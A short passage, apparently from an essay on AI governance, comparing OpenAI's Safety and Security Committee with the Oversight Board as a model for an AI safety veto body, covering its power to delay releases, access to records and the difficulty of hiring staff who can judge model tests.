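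Some differences suggest that staff would achieve more at an AI company than at the Oversight Board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release, so its staff could cite a missing test result as a reason to wait. Its members are also directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, which gives them a stronger claim to the company's records than an outside board has.

An AI safety veto body would, however, find it harder to hire suitable staff than the Oversight Board does. Many lawyers and regional experts can judge whether a post is hateful or a moderation rule is fair, but far fewer people can judge tests of AI models. AI companies can usually pay those people more than an oversight body could.
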